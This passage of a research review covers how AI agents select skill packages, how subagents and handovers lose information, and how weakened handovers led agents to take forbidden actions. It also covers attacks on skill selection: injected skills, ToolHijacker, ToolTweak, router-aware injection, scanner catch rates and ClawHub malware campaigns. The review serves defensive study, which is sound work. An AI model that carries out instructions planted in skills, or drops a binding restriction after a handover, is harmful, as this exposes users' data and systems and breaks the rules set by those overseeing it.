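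Chen and colleagues tested the method with three models on ALFWorld's household tasks and ScienceWorld's simulated experiments. It scored highest in 11 of 12 combinations of model, benchmark and test set. Its average lead over SkillRouter, the strongest alternative in most cases, was 4.2 points on ALFWorld and 1.4 on ScienceWorld. Each ALFWorld test set has about 140 tasks, so a lead of 4.2 points is about six tasks.

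They also removed parts of the method with two of the models. Removing the subtasks and states lowered scores by an average of 5.7 points. Keeping the subtasks but removing the arrows lowered them by 2.4 points, and choosing one skill for each subtask instead of each stage lowered them by 1.4. The full method picked about 1.3 skills per task, so at least 70% of tasks got only one. For most tasks, then, the benefit was a better match for a single skill, and the results are weaker evidence about mixed requests like the sales task.

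The comparison favoured SkillReranker somewhat. Each alternative's score was the average of its results with one skill and with two, not the better of them. The language model that split the tasks also had a list of the actions possible in each environment. Without a run that used no skills, the comparison can't show whether skills helped at all, and in the SelSkill experiments skills lowered success on ALFWorld before training. SkillReranker used the fewest tokens during execution in 11 of 12 combinations, but this excludes the tokens used to split the task and rank the skills.

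### Running each skill in its own context

SkillReranker still puts all its chosen skills into one context. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared this approach with running each skill as a subagent. In their subagent condition, the main agent writes a task and any input information, and the subagent receives both along with the skill's body.

The researchers used two sets of skill packages in the OpenHands harness. The curated packages came from SkillsBench and rarely stated what a skill needs or returns. For the contract packages, they ran GPT-5.3 Codex three times on each of the benchmark's 87 tasks, then had coding agents turn the successful runs into three to five packages per task. This produced usable packages for 64 tasks, and all the results are for those tasks.

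One contract package, from a software security audit, takes the location of a scanner's report, a severity filter and a list of columns, and returns a list of vulnerability records with eight named fields. A main agent can tell from this description what to send and what it will get back.

Working in the main context matched or beat using subagents for every model with the curated packages, but subagents did better with the contract packages, and the smaller models gained most. The sales task suggests a reason for this difference. A typical PowerPoint skill explains how to lay out a chart but doesn't mention that someone must supply the figures. The main context already contains them, but a subagent that receives only "make slides about last quarter's sales" has to find them again or make them up.

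When the researchers then added descriptions of irrelevant tools to the context, subagents lost less accuracy than the agent that kept everything in its main context. This fits the idea that subagents help by keeping each context short.

For GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, subagents shortened the longest context of a run on more than 80% of tasks. For weaker models, the reduction was smaller, and sometimes the longest context grew instead. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest this was because weaker models often gave up early when they worked in one context, which kept that context short. Subagents also used substantially more tokens in total, because the main agent had to repeat information it already held.

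Splitting a task across contexts can use fewer tokens than keeping it in one. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) models how many tokens are used by carrying earlier text through later steps. In a simplified version, an agent does an analysis and then makes slides from it. The analysis leaves L tokens in the context, the handover has h tokens, and making the slides takes n model calls. A single context carries all L tokens through those calls, while a separate context for the slides carries only h, which saves n(L − h) tokens. If L = 30,000, h = 1,000 and n = 15, the saving is 435,000 tokens.

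*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates the possible saving by replaying recorded runs. Each call in the replay received only the earlier steps its subtask depended on. Input fell by 8% in the shortest tasks and 33% in the longest. However, the replay kept the agents' steps the same, and real subagents add steps. They need briefs and often reread the same files, which *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) identifies as the largest recurring cost of its own system. In the example above, 22 extra calls of 20,000 tokens each would cancel the saving. The subagents in the SkillsBench experiment also called more skills per task, so part of their higher token use probably came from doing more work.

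### Packages written from the answers

The contract packages came from successful runs on the same tasks that the researchers then used for testing, so the result is weaker evidence about how subagents would do on new tasks. The overlap doesn't explain why subagents did better, because both ways of running skills used the same packages.

The audit package described above requires a report "from the scan step" and settings "from the audit plan", both of which other packages for the same task produce. The packages therefore already divide the task in a way that worked, and the agent mainly has to call them in the right order. For a new task, the agent would have to work out the split itself. A bad split would probably do more harm with subagents, since they cannot look back at the original request.

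The other 23 tasks are probably harder on average, because a package required at least one successful run. The contract packages also differed from the curated ones in content and style, so the comparison was not controlled, as Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge. Deleting only the contracts from the new packages would show how much the contracts matter. Writing packages from some tasks and testing them on others would show whether the advantage carries over.

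The experiment also does not test how well agents decide when to delegate, because their instructions named the available skills and discouraged the agents from solving subtasks themselves. In ordinary use, an agent often has to decide whether a separate context is worth the extra work.

### Flat and hierarchical libraries

An appendix to the same study tests four ways of organising the contract packages, all with Qwen3.5-9B:

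- A flat library lists every skill at once.
- A tree puts each skill in one group that a language model chose.
- A graph can put the same skill in several groups.
- A task tree groups skills by the benchmark task for which the researchers wrote them.

The graph and the task tree did best. The graph is the more useful result, because choosing the right branch of the task tree leaves the agent with only the packages for its own task, and a real library doesn't label packages by task. The graph's lead over the tree suggests that offering more than one way to reach a skill helps. For example, the report-mailing skill could appear under both "communication" and "reporting". Deeper hierarchies brought no further gain.

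Piriyakulkij and colleagues also varied where the skills ran. In the best arrangement, the agent opened group entries in the main context and ran the skills themselves as subagents. This makes sense because a group entry only leads to further choices and has no result to return. They tested only one 9-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether stronger models would benefit as much.

### One agent against several

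Li tested the reverse change, replacing several agents with one. Each original agent had a role, such as solving a problem or checking the answer. Li turned these roles into three or four skills in a single prompt, and GPT-4o-mini worked through them in one call.

| Benchmark | Roles | Accuracy, several agents | Accuracy, one agent | Tokens, several | Tokens, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Decompose, solve, verify | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
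| HumanEval, programming | Write, criticise, refine | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine facts | Plan, retrieve, reason, combine | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

The single agent used 54% fewer tokens on average and took about half the time. The accuracy comparison is rough. For HumanEval, Li checked only whether the code was valid Python syntax, so a score of 100% does not mean that the programs worked. The other accuracies are consistent with tests of 50 questions each. If the tests were that size, the differences would be one question and two questions.

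Li's result and the SkillsBench result are compatible. Separate contexts used more tokens in both, but the results differ on whether they also improved the work. The tasks explain much of that difference. Li's longest task took about 4,400 tokens even with four agents, so a single context was never crowded. SkillsBench tasks involve many tool calls and long outputs, so a separate context can keep out more material.

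Handovers also worked differently in Li's method, which requires the agents to share their full history, use the same model and work in an order that one agent can follow. It excludes systems that need independent attempts or private information. When agents share their history, almost no information is lost between roles, so separate agents mostly repeat text. Subagents work without that shared history to keep their context shorter, and good contracts limit how much information is lost. Li's agent also had every skill in its prompt and no large library to search.

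A third comparison uses real tools but no skill packages. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, asked four models for lists of facts, such as the release years of five books. In the single-agent condition, the agent searched the web itself. In the delegation conditions, a main agent without web access wrote a brief for each item it delegated, and a subagent using the same model did the search. Depending on the condition, the main agent either had to delegate every item or was allowed to answer from memory.

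Across 32 combinations of model, dataset and time period, compulsory delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 and better in 10. Optional delegation did worse in 22 and better in seven. For facts that predate the models' training cutoff, average accuracy was about the same for all three. For newer facts, it was 75% for the single agent, 66% with compulsory delegation and 64% with optional delegation. GPT-5's accuracy fell the most, from 89% to 35% on recent economic growth rates when it had to delegate.

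The delegating systems could make more searches in total, so a smaller budget doesn't explain their worse results. The items were independent of each other, which should have made the task easy to split. The result resembles the one for curated skills, where subagents lacked clear contracts, and it suggests that the losses from handovers can outweigh the benefit of a shorter context. However, Qwen3-30B did better with compulsory delegation in six of its eight conditions.

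### What gets lost at a handover

Some errors began in the main agent's brief to its subagent. In one case, the user wanted the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel. GPT-5 asked its subagent about a song with the same title and correctly got 2015, the song's release year. Stojanovska and colleagues found that when GPT-5 delegated a question about a recent book and specified the type of work, the type was right only 4–6% of the time. The single agent also guessed wrong, but it could see the search results that contradicted its guesses.

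Under compulsory delegation, error messages were lost between the subagents and the main agent, which often did not know which source had failed and could send another subagent to the same page. When a website refused access, the single agent answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation. Telling subagents to report such failures helped only a little. The affected items may also have differed in difficulty between the two setups, so lost messages may not explain the whole gap.

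A restriction can remain in the text passed between model calls but no longer be treated as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented office tasks that contained a ban, such as not sharing a file until a security team approves it. One model call identified the ban correctly, another wrote a handover, and a third chose an action based on the handover without seeing the full policy. The main experiment had 1,296 runs.

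No run broke the restriction when the last step received it directly in its original form. Handovers that left the problem for someone else to resolve weakened the restriction in 76.7% of cases, and the agent then chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened it in 97.2% of cases, and the agent then chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. For example, a ban on sending could become a note that approval was "a formality".

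Sun and colleagues designed the handovers to put restrictions under pressure, and the last agent was instructed not to stop for mere caveats, so these results don't estimate how often ordinary agents break rules. The repair test is more informative because it changed the same 64 handovers and ran each with two executors. Adding the stop instruction, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Adding all but the stop instruction reduced it to 7.0%.

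The sales analysis might find that finance must approve the northern figures before anyone sends them. A handover that reads "Northern figures awaiting approval" gives their status but doesn't prohibit sending them. A safer handover would include an instruction not to send the slides until finance approves the figures, the name of the person to ask, and an instruction to save a draft. An output contract that lists only totals and a chart has no field for the approval status or these instructions.

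An instruction to check authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handovers still contained a weakened restriction. Testing only the final action would miss this weakened restriction, and another agent without the instruction could still act on it.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents, gives a more natural rate. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the main agent had a required field name but never passed it to a subagent. In one build, the program had to review a contract stored under "file_data", but the subagent's code looked under three other names and never found it. Among builds for compliance review, those with such a loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Some of that gap may come from other mistakes by the same agents. The count of 29 is a minimum because it leaves out details that arrived after the code was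 finished.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites a finance experiment in which Li and Wang used a 32-billion-parameter model. The loss of policy facts rose from 0% with one agent to 85% with a main agent and subagents. The review also cites evidence that a single agent can lose restrictions when its harness summarises a long context. Keeping all the work in one context therefore protects a restriction only while its original text stays there.

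### Wrong, needless and outdated subtasks

A bad split can spoil a task even if every handover is accurate. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) examined 204 runs of three agent systems, 104 of which failed. The causes included illogical subtasks and plans that later agents could not carry out. The study didn't measure how much a better split would have helped.

A direct test would compare how the same agent performs with a good split and a bad one. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (2025) comes fairly close. On database questions, its method, which splits tasks by a formal measure of complexity, scored 3 to 8 points higher than Tree-of-Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the split may not explain the whole gap.

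Researchers have mostly argued that early mistakes do the most damage without measuring whether they do. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes backups too early, leaving later steps with no way to recover. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that long tasks may fail so often because agents rarely detect and undo early errors.

The evidence on needless subtasks is better. In SkillReranker's tests, choosing a skill for every subtask did slightly worse than combining some subtasks into stages. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments, main agents delegated a task again after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones. The agents already had the correct answer, so delegating again could only add cost or replace it with a wrong one.

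Whether a subtask is worth delegating also depends on the model. *The Harness Effect* (2026), an evaluation of its authors' own harness, scored delegation at about 0.85 out of 1 for the two strongest models and 0.42–0.45 for the fastest, cheapest group. The SkillsBench experiment was more encouraging for small models, which gained the most from subagents. Its contract packages may explain the difference, since they spared the small models most of the work of splitting the task and writing briefs.

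Very small subtasks are sometimes useful. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) breaks a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors as it goes. It treats a badly formatted answer as a sign that the reasoning may also be wrong. This approach requires steps that a program can define and check separately, which is easier when calculating a column of totals than when writing a persuasive slide.

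A plan can also start well and become outdated. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* describes agents that repeated the same failed subtask until they ran out of attempts. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies users' reports of failures, 35 reports (0.5%) concerned agents that did not adapt when circumstances changed, and another 863 (13.0%) concerned agents that ignored explicit instructions. Users probably notice a broken instruction more easily than a plan that should have changed, so these figures don't show how common each failure is.

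Once an agent notices the change, it can repair part of the plan or write a new one. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) offers a theory of this choice and cites experiments on it. In one experiment on itineraries, repair kept 86–92% of the original content, while replanning kept 57–65%. Repair also succeeded at least as often, except when the strongest model replanned after compound disruptions. In the earlier example of missing figures in a PDF, the agent can add one subtask and keep the rest of its plan. If the spreadsheet covers the wrong quarter and the manager has left the company, the agent would probably do better to write a new plan.

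## Attack experiments on skill selection

The experiments so far cover only accidental wrong choices of skill. An attacker can also cause a wrong choice by publishing an injected skill, which does its advertised work but also carries instructions that serve the attacker. In the sales task, a report-mailing skill could send the slides to the manager and a copy to a stranger. The copy may go unnoticed because the manager still gets the slides.

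### Two conditions for harm

An injected skill does harm only if the agent selects it and then carries out its harmful instruction. The attack success rate is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(selected) × P(carried out | selected)

The last term is the probability that the agent carries out the harmful instruction once it has selected the skill. Suppose a router picks the injected skill from many mailing skills in 10% of tasks. If the agent then carries out the instruction 80% of the time, the attack succeeds in 8% of tasks. An experiment that gives the agent the injected skill directly would measure a success rate of 80%.

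Raising one probability can also lower the other. If the attacker rewrites the skill to suit the router, selection might rise to 30% while the agent's compliance falls to 60%. The attack would then succeed in 18% of tasks.

When an agent uses a router, an injected skill must first reach the shortlist and then be selected by the model. None of the experiments below measured shortlisting, selection and the harmful action together.

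The formula leaves out harm from skills the agent never activates. Their descriptions are still in the context, so harmful text in a description can influence the agent.

### Agents that already have the injected skill

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when the injected skill is already installed and suits the task. The benchmark has 23 skills and 202 pairs of an injection and a user task. In 76 pairs, the injection calls for an obviously harmful action, such as deleting the user's files. The other 126 are contextual, meaning the same action could be legitimate or harmful depending on the company's rules. For example, copying each document to an outside server is a sensible backup if the company has approved the server, but data theft if it has not.

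The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. An attack counted as a success if the agent carried out the injected action, whether or not it also finished the user's task. The table shows the results for obvious injections. The last column gives the share of injections that worked in at least one of the five positions tried in the skill file.

| Model | Success, one run | At least one success in five |
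|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The columns use different sets of injections and different judges, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, if each attempt had an independent 42.7% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 94% of the time, far more often than the 61.1% measured for GPT-5.2-Codex. The gap is probably because some injections work on a given model almost every time and others almost never.

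An agent that doesn't open a skill cannot follow an injection in its body, so a low attack success rate does not always mean good judgement. In Song and Wei's experiment, Haiku 4.5 sometimes ignored even helpful skills, which may explain a small part of its result.

Contextual injections succeeded more often. With no company policy in the system prompt, agents carried them out in 41.0% (Haiku 4.5) to 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases. Many of these are not clear failures, because the agent had no way to know that the action was forbidden. Schmotz and colleagues therefore added a policy that either forbade or authorised the action. They also tested attacks in which the attacker controls one sentence of the skill's description as well as the body. The averages below cover three models.

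| Policy | Injection in the body only | Injection in the description too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Action authorised | 43.1% | 50.1% |

With the injection only in the body, agents carried out a forbidden action about a quarter of the time and an authorised one less than half the time. The policy clearly influenced them, but a gap of 17 percentage points is small given that the policy determines whether the action is right. With the sentence in the description, agents carried out the forbidden action 43.7% of the time, close to the 46.8% measured with no policy, so the sentence cancelled most of the benefit of forbidding the action.

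Injections that moved the harmful action into a script succeeded more often than text-only injections. The success rates were 71.8% against 53.8% for contextual injections and 62.8% against 53.7% for obvious ones. Agents often ran the script without reading it, which staged loading allows to save tokens.

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference while building a test set for detection tools. A program generated malicious skills, and a real coding agent loaded each one in a sandbox, where monitoring software checked whether the intended harm occurred. The software confirmed the harm in 94.5% of cases for skills with harmful code and in 75.8% for skills with harmful instructions. The program used feedback from failed skills to improve later ones, so these are not ordinary attack success rates. They do suggest that an attacker can usually get a malicious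 skill to work once an agent loads it.

A quarter of the attack types that Guo and colleagues defined split the harm between the instructions and a script, so neither has to look fully malicious on its own. Splitting a harmful task between subagents can also hide its purpose from a subagent that sees only one part.

The models in *Skill-Inject* date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The benchmark also measures attacks better than it measures whether the user's own task still succeeds. According to *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026), a successful attack can destroy the files needed to score the user's task in 39 of 139 instances. The most important limitation is that the benchmark assumes the user has already installed the skill, so it doesn't measure how often injected skills get installed. Li and colleagues point out that,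 once a skill is installed, a single approval gives its instructions lasting authority.

### How descriptions sway the choice

Researchers first studied this question with tools, which models also choose by name and description. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added one malicious tool to libraries of 199 and 9,650 ordinary ones. For each request, a retriever picked five candidates and the model chose one. The attack, ToolHijacker, succeeded if the model chose the malicious tool.

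Both versions of the attack succeeded 70–100% of the time across eight models. The attacker could not see the library, the retriever or the model, and had to prepare the malicious tool's description using substitutes for them. In the larger library, the retriever still put the malicious tool among its five candidates for at least 95% of requests.

Five simpler attacks, which mostly just ordered the model to choose the tool, succeeded in at most 32% of cases on GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the retriever, which rarely returned descriptions barely related to the request. They tested the two parts of their description separately on one task. With only the part written for the retriever, the retriever always shortlisted the tool, but the model chose it at most 5% of the time. With only the part written for the model, the model chose the tool 63% of the time in one version of the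 attack and 16% in the other. With the complete description, it chose the tool at least 95% of the time in both versions.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the tools did nothing harmful in the test, so the results are best read as early evidence that an attacker has to get past the retriever as well as the model.

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested only the model's choice of tool. Models were given five comparable tools for each of ten tasks, so unbiased models would choose each tool 20% of the time. The attack repeatedly revised one tool's name and description to make the model choose it more often. The researchers compared this attack with adding fixed promotional text to the description, and then tested a defence in which the model rewrote all the descriptions in neutral language. The table shows how often each model chose the promoted tool.

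| Model | No change | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, neutral rewrite | Fixed text | Fixed text, neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 68.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 89.5% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 30.1% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 61.3% | 32.7% |
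| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 38.1% | 20.4% |

For five of the six models, the fixed text worked better than the automated attack, ToolTweak, so influencing a model's choice of tool does not require much skill. The neutral rewrite removed most of the fixed text's effect but less of ToolTweak's, possibly because the rewrite changed only descriptions, while ToolTweak also changes names. In a separate test, two identical tools whose names differed only in their final number had very different selection rates. When Sneh and colleagues let ToolTweak adapt to the rewritten descriptions, it regained part of its lost effect on four models and all of it on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

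Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, ran a similar test on real skills. They took 100 popular skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and made four copies of each with one sentence added to the description. The sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, told the agent to use it, or claimed the skill was well maintained or trustworthy. Four models then chose between the original and a copy in 2,000 trials each. On average, the models chose the copy 77.6% of the time, although both versions did the same work.

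That percentage is not directly comparable with ToolTweak's, because the chance baseline is 50% with two options but 20% in ToolTweak. It means the altered skill was about 3.5 times as likely to be chosen as its rival. If the same ratio held against each of four rivals, the altered skill would be chosen about 46% of the time, which is within ToolTweak's range of 34–82%. The two experiments therefore roughly agree, even though one concerns tools and the other skills.

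In a separate experiment, Saha and colleagues added about 20 tokens to the end of a skill's SKILL.md to raise its position in search results. Ranked against 20 popular skills of the same kind, the altered skill reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. A random ranking would put it in the top ten about half the time.

Many registries also rank skills by popularity, which makes these attacks harder. Under a ranking formula modelled on ClawHub's, altered skills with an average number of downloads beat the baseline in 74% of cases. For newly published skills, the figure fell from 94% at launch to 40% an hour later. Ranking by popularity is only a partial defence because an attacker could wait for downloads or try to inflate them.

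These three studies show that wording can change an agent's choice between equally useful options, but not that it can make an agent prefer a plainly unsuitable skill. For example, a sentence of praise might lead an agent to choose one mailing skill over another without leading it to use either one to analyse a spreadsheet.

### Competition with 2,000 other skills

In autumn 2026, Najjar, Scionis and colleagues combined the two conditions for harm in one experiment, reported in *Surviving the Router*. They sorted the 75 tasks from the SkillRouter tests into eight fields, such as documents and data science. For each pairing of a field with one of eight kinds of harm, they made one injected skill and put it among 2,000 benign skills, including those the tasks needed.

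An attack counted as successful only if the router ranked the injected skill first out of 2,001 and the agent, GPT-5.4 in Codex, then ran the skill's harmful script. The researchers checked the log or the file system to confirm that it ran.

When skills had to compete for selection, existing injections succeeded 87–97% less often. For example, an injection that works 80% of the time once loaded would then succeed in only about 2–10% of tasks. In the main tests, the router ranked the unmodified benign skill first every time. It ranked skills modified by SkillJect, an earlier attack that does not account for the router, first in only 11.0% of tasks, because the added harmful material made them look less relevant.

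Najjar and colleagues then built a version of the attack that accounts for the router. The table compares the two attacks on the original tasks, reworded tasks and new tasks from the same fields. The last column is attack success divided by the share ranked first.

| Tasks | Attack | Ranked first | Attack success | Harm carried out once ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SkillJect | 11.0% | 10.0% | 91% |
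| | Router-aware | 32.3% | 22.0% | 68% |
| Reworded | SkillJect | 4.0% | 1.0% | 25% |
| | Router-aware | 30.0% | 11.5% | 38% |
| New | SkillJect | 0.2% | 0.2% | – |
| | Router-aware | 13.9% | 5.4% | 39% |

On the original tasks, skills written with the router in mind were ranked first nearly three times as often, but the attack succeeded only about twice as often. Once ranked first, these skills were less likely to get the agent to run the script. A skill needs text about the task to rank well, but it also needs clear instructions to get the agent to run a script. Consistent with this, adding a reward for blending in with the rest of the skill made the router rank the attack first more often but lowered overall success.

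The 22.0% result overstates the attack's likely success, because the researchers tested the skills on the same 75 tasks they used to design them. The attack succeeded 5.4% of the time on new tasks, which give a better indication of how a published skill would affect strangers. On reworded tasks, the ranking held up well, and most of the drop in success came from the agent not running the script. On new tasks, both probabilities were much lower than on the original tasks.

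An attack success rate of 5.4% per task can still add up to a large risk for a user. If outcomes were independent across tasks, the probability of at least one successful attack in 20 tasks would be 67%. The real figure is probably lower, since an injected skill that fails on one task is likely to fail on similar ones.

ToolHijacker's malicious tools reached the shortlist far more often than these skills ranked first, even though ToolHijacker's library was almost five times as large. This is partly because reaching the top five is easier than ranking first. ToolHijacker also prepared a separate tool for each kind of request, whereas each injected skill here had to cover three to 13 tasks. The router-aware skills did best in documents, the smallest field, where they ranked first in 91.7% of cases. However, that field has only three tasks, and the pattern across the other fields is uneven.

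Changing the system around the skill reduced the danger but did not remove it. Moving the router-aware skills from Codex to the OpenHands harness lowered their success rate from 22.0% to 16.2%, though it stayed above 10% on four of the five models tested. Skills designed for SkillRouter's small models did slightly better against BM25, the word-overlap formula (26.4% versus 23.3%), but succeeded only 4.9% of the time against a pair of much larger search models. A company therefore could not rely on protection from using a different router than the one the attacker practiced on.

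Some details of the study limit how much weight its exact figures can bear:

- The attacker could query the router for scores, which a private router might not allow.
- The agent received the top-ranked skill and did not choose from a list. In practice, an agent might reject the top candidate or choose an injected skill further down.
- A few of the detailed SkillJect results show more successful attacks than first places, which the definition of success rules out.
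- SkillJect did better after the researchers added 780 similar distractors (16.0% ranked first, up from 11.0%). Extra competitors cannot move an unchanged skill up a ranking, so something else must have differed between the tests.

Regardless of the exact decimals, competition from other skills stopped most injections that ignored the router, and attackers who designed for the router got past it more often. Selection is therefore a partial barrier. Attackers can weaken it, but it still stops most attempts on unfamiliar tasks.

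### Scanning skills before the router sees them

A marketplace could also try to keep injected skills out of the library, so that the router never ranks them. Najjar and colleagues tested two scanners, Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, on 24 router-aware skills, eight SkillJect skills and the 2,000 benign skills. They ran each scanner once with only fixed rules and program analysis, and once more with each of two language models added.

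| Scanner | Language model | Router-aware skills caught | SkillJect skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 8 | 2.35% |
| Cisco | Qwen3.8-27B | 18 of 24 | 6 of 8 | 2.40% |
| Cisco | GPT-5.4 | 2 of 24 | 1 of 8 | 3.15% |
| NVIDIA | None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 8 | 2.80% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.8-27B | 19 of 24 | 7 of 8 | 4.20% |
| NVIDIA | GPT-5.4 | 12 of 24 | 4 of 8 | 8.10% |

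Without a language model, both scanners missed every injected skill while flagging dozens of benign ones. Adding a model helped, but the choice of model mattered more than the choice of scanner. Qwen3.8-27B caught more injected skills than GPT-5.4 in both scanners and raised fewer false alarms.

False alarms matter because most skills in a marketplace are presumably harmless. If one skill in 1,000 carried an injection like these, 100,000 skills would include 100 injected ones. At its measured rates, the best combination, NVIDIA's scanner with Qwen3.8-27B, would catch 79 of them and also flag about 4,200 benign skills. A reviewer would have to check roughly 54 flagged skills to find each real attack.

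All the injected skills in this test carried the same harmful script, so catch rates for other attacks could be very different. The skills were also not designed to avoid scanners. An attacker could test a skill against a public scanner before publishing it, just as skills were tested against a router in the router-aware attack.

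## Malicious skills found in public marketplaces

In the attack experiments, researchers wrote the injected skills themselves. Scans of public marketplaces show how often real attackers publish malicious skills. But publication is only the first of several steps that lead to harm, and the evidence differs for each step.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Someone uploads the skill or puts it in a public code repository | Account and repository histories |
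| Listing | A marketplace shows the skill to users, perhaps after scanning it | Scans of the marketplace |
| Installation | A user or agent copies the skill to a computer | The marketplace's install counter |
| Activation | The agent puts the skill's body in its context | Logs from users' agents |
| Harm | The agent or user carries out the harmful instruction | Traces on victims' computers |

Researchers can also run a skill in a sandbox. This shows what happens when an agent follows the skill, but not whether any user's agent has done so.

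An employee in the sales example might install a report-mailing skill from a marketplace. The agent would activate it only when someone asked to email a report, perhaps weeks later. Neither a marketplace scan nor an install counter would record that activation.

Marketplaces also differ in where their skills are stored. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares three marketplaces. ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, hosts the skills itself. Vercel's Skills.sh lists skills kept in GitHub repositories, and its command-line tool downloads them from there at installation. A skill joins the list when someone installs it with this tool while usage reporting is on, so there is no separate publishing step. SkillsDirectory also points to GitHub but moderates submissions.

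### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and can execute commands there, which makes its users attractive targets. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports that OpenSourceMalware counted at least 14 malicious uploads between 27 and 29 January 2026. By 1 February the count on ClawHub and GitHub had passed 230, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026).

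VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported 314 malicious skills from a single user, hightower6eu, in *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026). One of them posed as a tool for Yahoo Finance data. Its instructions required users to first download and run another program, which was a trojan on Windows and a password stealer on macOS. The skill itself contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it.

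At about the same time, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) counted 341 malicious skills, or 11.9%, and attributed 335 of them to one campaign it named ClawHavoc. Many were copies with nearly identical names, such as "auto-updater" followed by random characters.

The VirusTotal and Koi counts overlap heavily. Both reports list the same Windows program and the same macOS program, with identical digital fingerprints, so adding 314 and 341 would count many skills twice. The number of listings is also a poor measure of the number of attackers, because Koi grouped its 341 skills into one large campaign and three much smaller attacks. Each extra copy still makes users more likely to find a malicious skill when they search.

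Most of these skills caused harm through their setup step, which a user or agent might run immediately after installation, so an agent did not need to select them for a task. Two of Koi's other cases more closely resembled the injected skills in the experiments. They provided a working search of a prediction market, but the same code also opened a connection that gave the attacker control of the computer.

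On 16 February, Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen to just under 8%.

Koi's figure of just under 8% is better supported than the higher share given in *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026). *SKILLLITE* states that ClawHavoc had planted more than 800 skills in ClawHub, "roughly 20% of the registry", and attributes this to the technology company Cisco in March 2026. The number of skills fits Koi's count of 824, but the percentage would require a registry of only about 4,100 skills. Holzbauer and colleagues recorded 18,412 skills on ClawHub on 9 March, which would put the share at about 4.5%. The higher share may come from dividing the later count of malicious skills by an earlier size of the registry, but *SKILLLITE* does not give the calculation.

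Other counts differ because they measure different things:

- Antiy's *ClawHavoc* reports at least 1,184 malicious skills, including 677 from hightower6eu. This covers every malicious skill that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including those that the operators had since removed.
- Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* gives a share of around 17% for the first week of February. According to SecurityBrief UK, Bitdefender did not disclose how many skills it had analysed.
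- Snyk (2026) gives 13%, but this is the share of skills with a critical security flaw. An honest author can write a skill with a serious flaw.

Most of these counts come from companies that sell security products and so have a reason to publish large numbers, though the numbers may still be right. Koi's report ends by promoting the company's scanner, and VirusTotal's introduces a new scanning feature. Koi named all 341 skills and both companies published file fingerprints, so other researchers could check their findings. They could not check Bitdefender's 17% this way without knowing the sample.

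### Scans of more than 100,000 skills

Academic researchers have since scanned much larger collections. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, June 2026) reports on 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. The researchers used a small model to choose which passages a large model should read, because having the large model read every skill in full is expensive.

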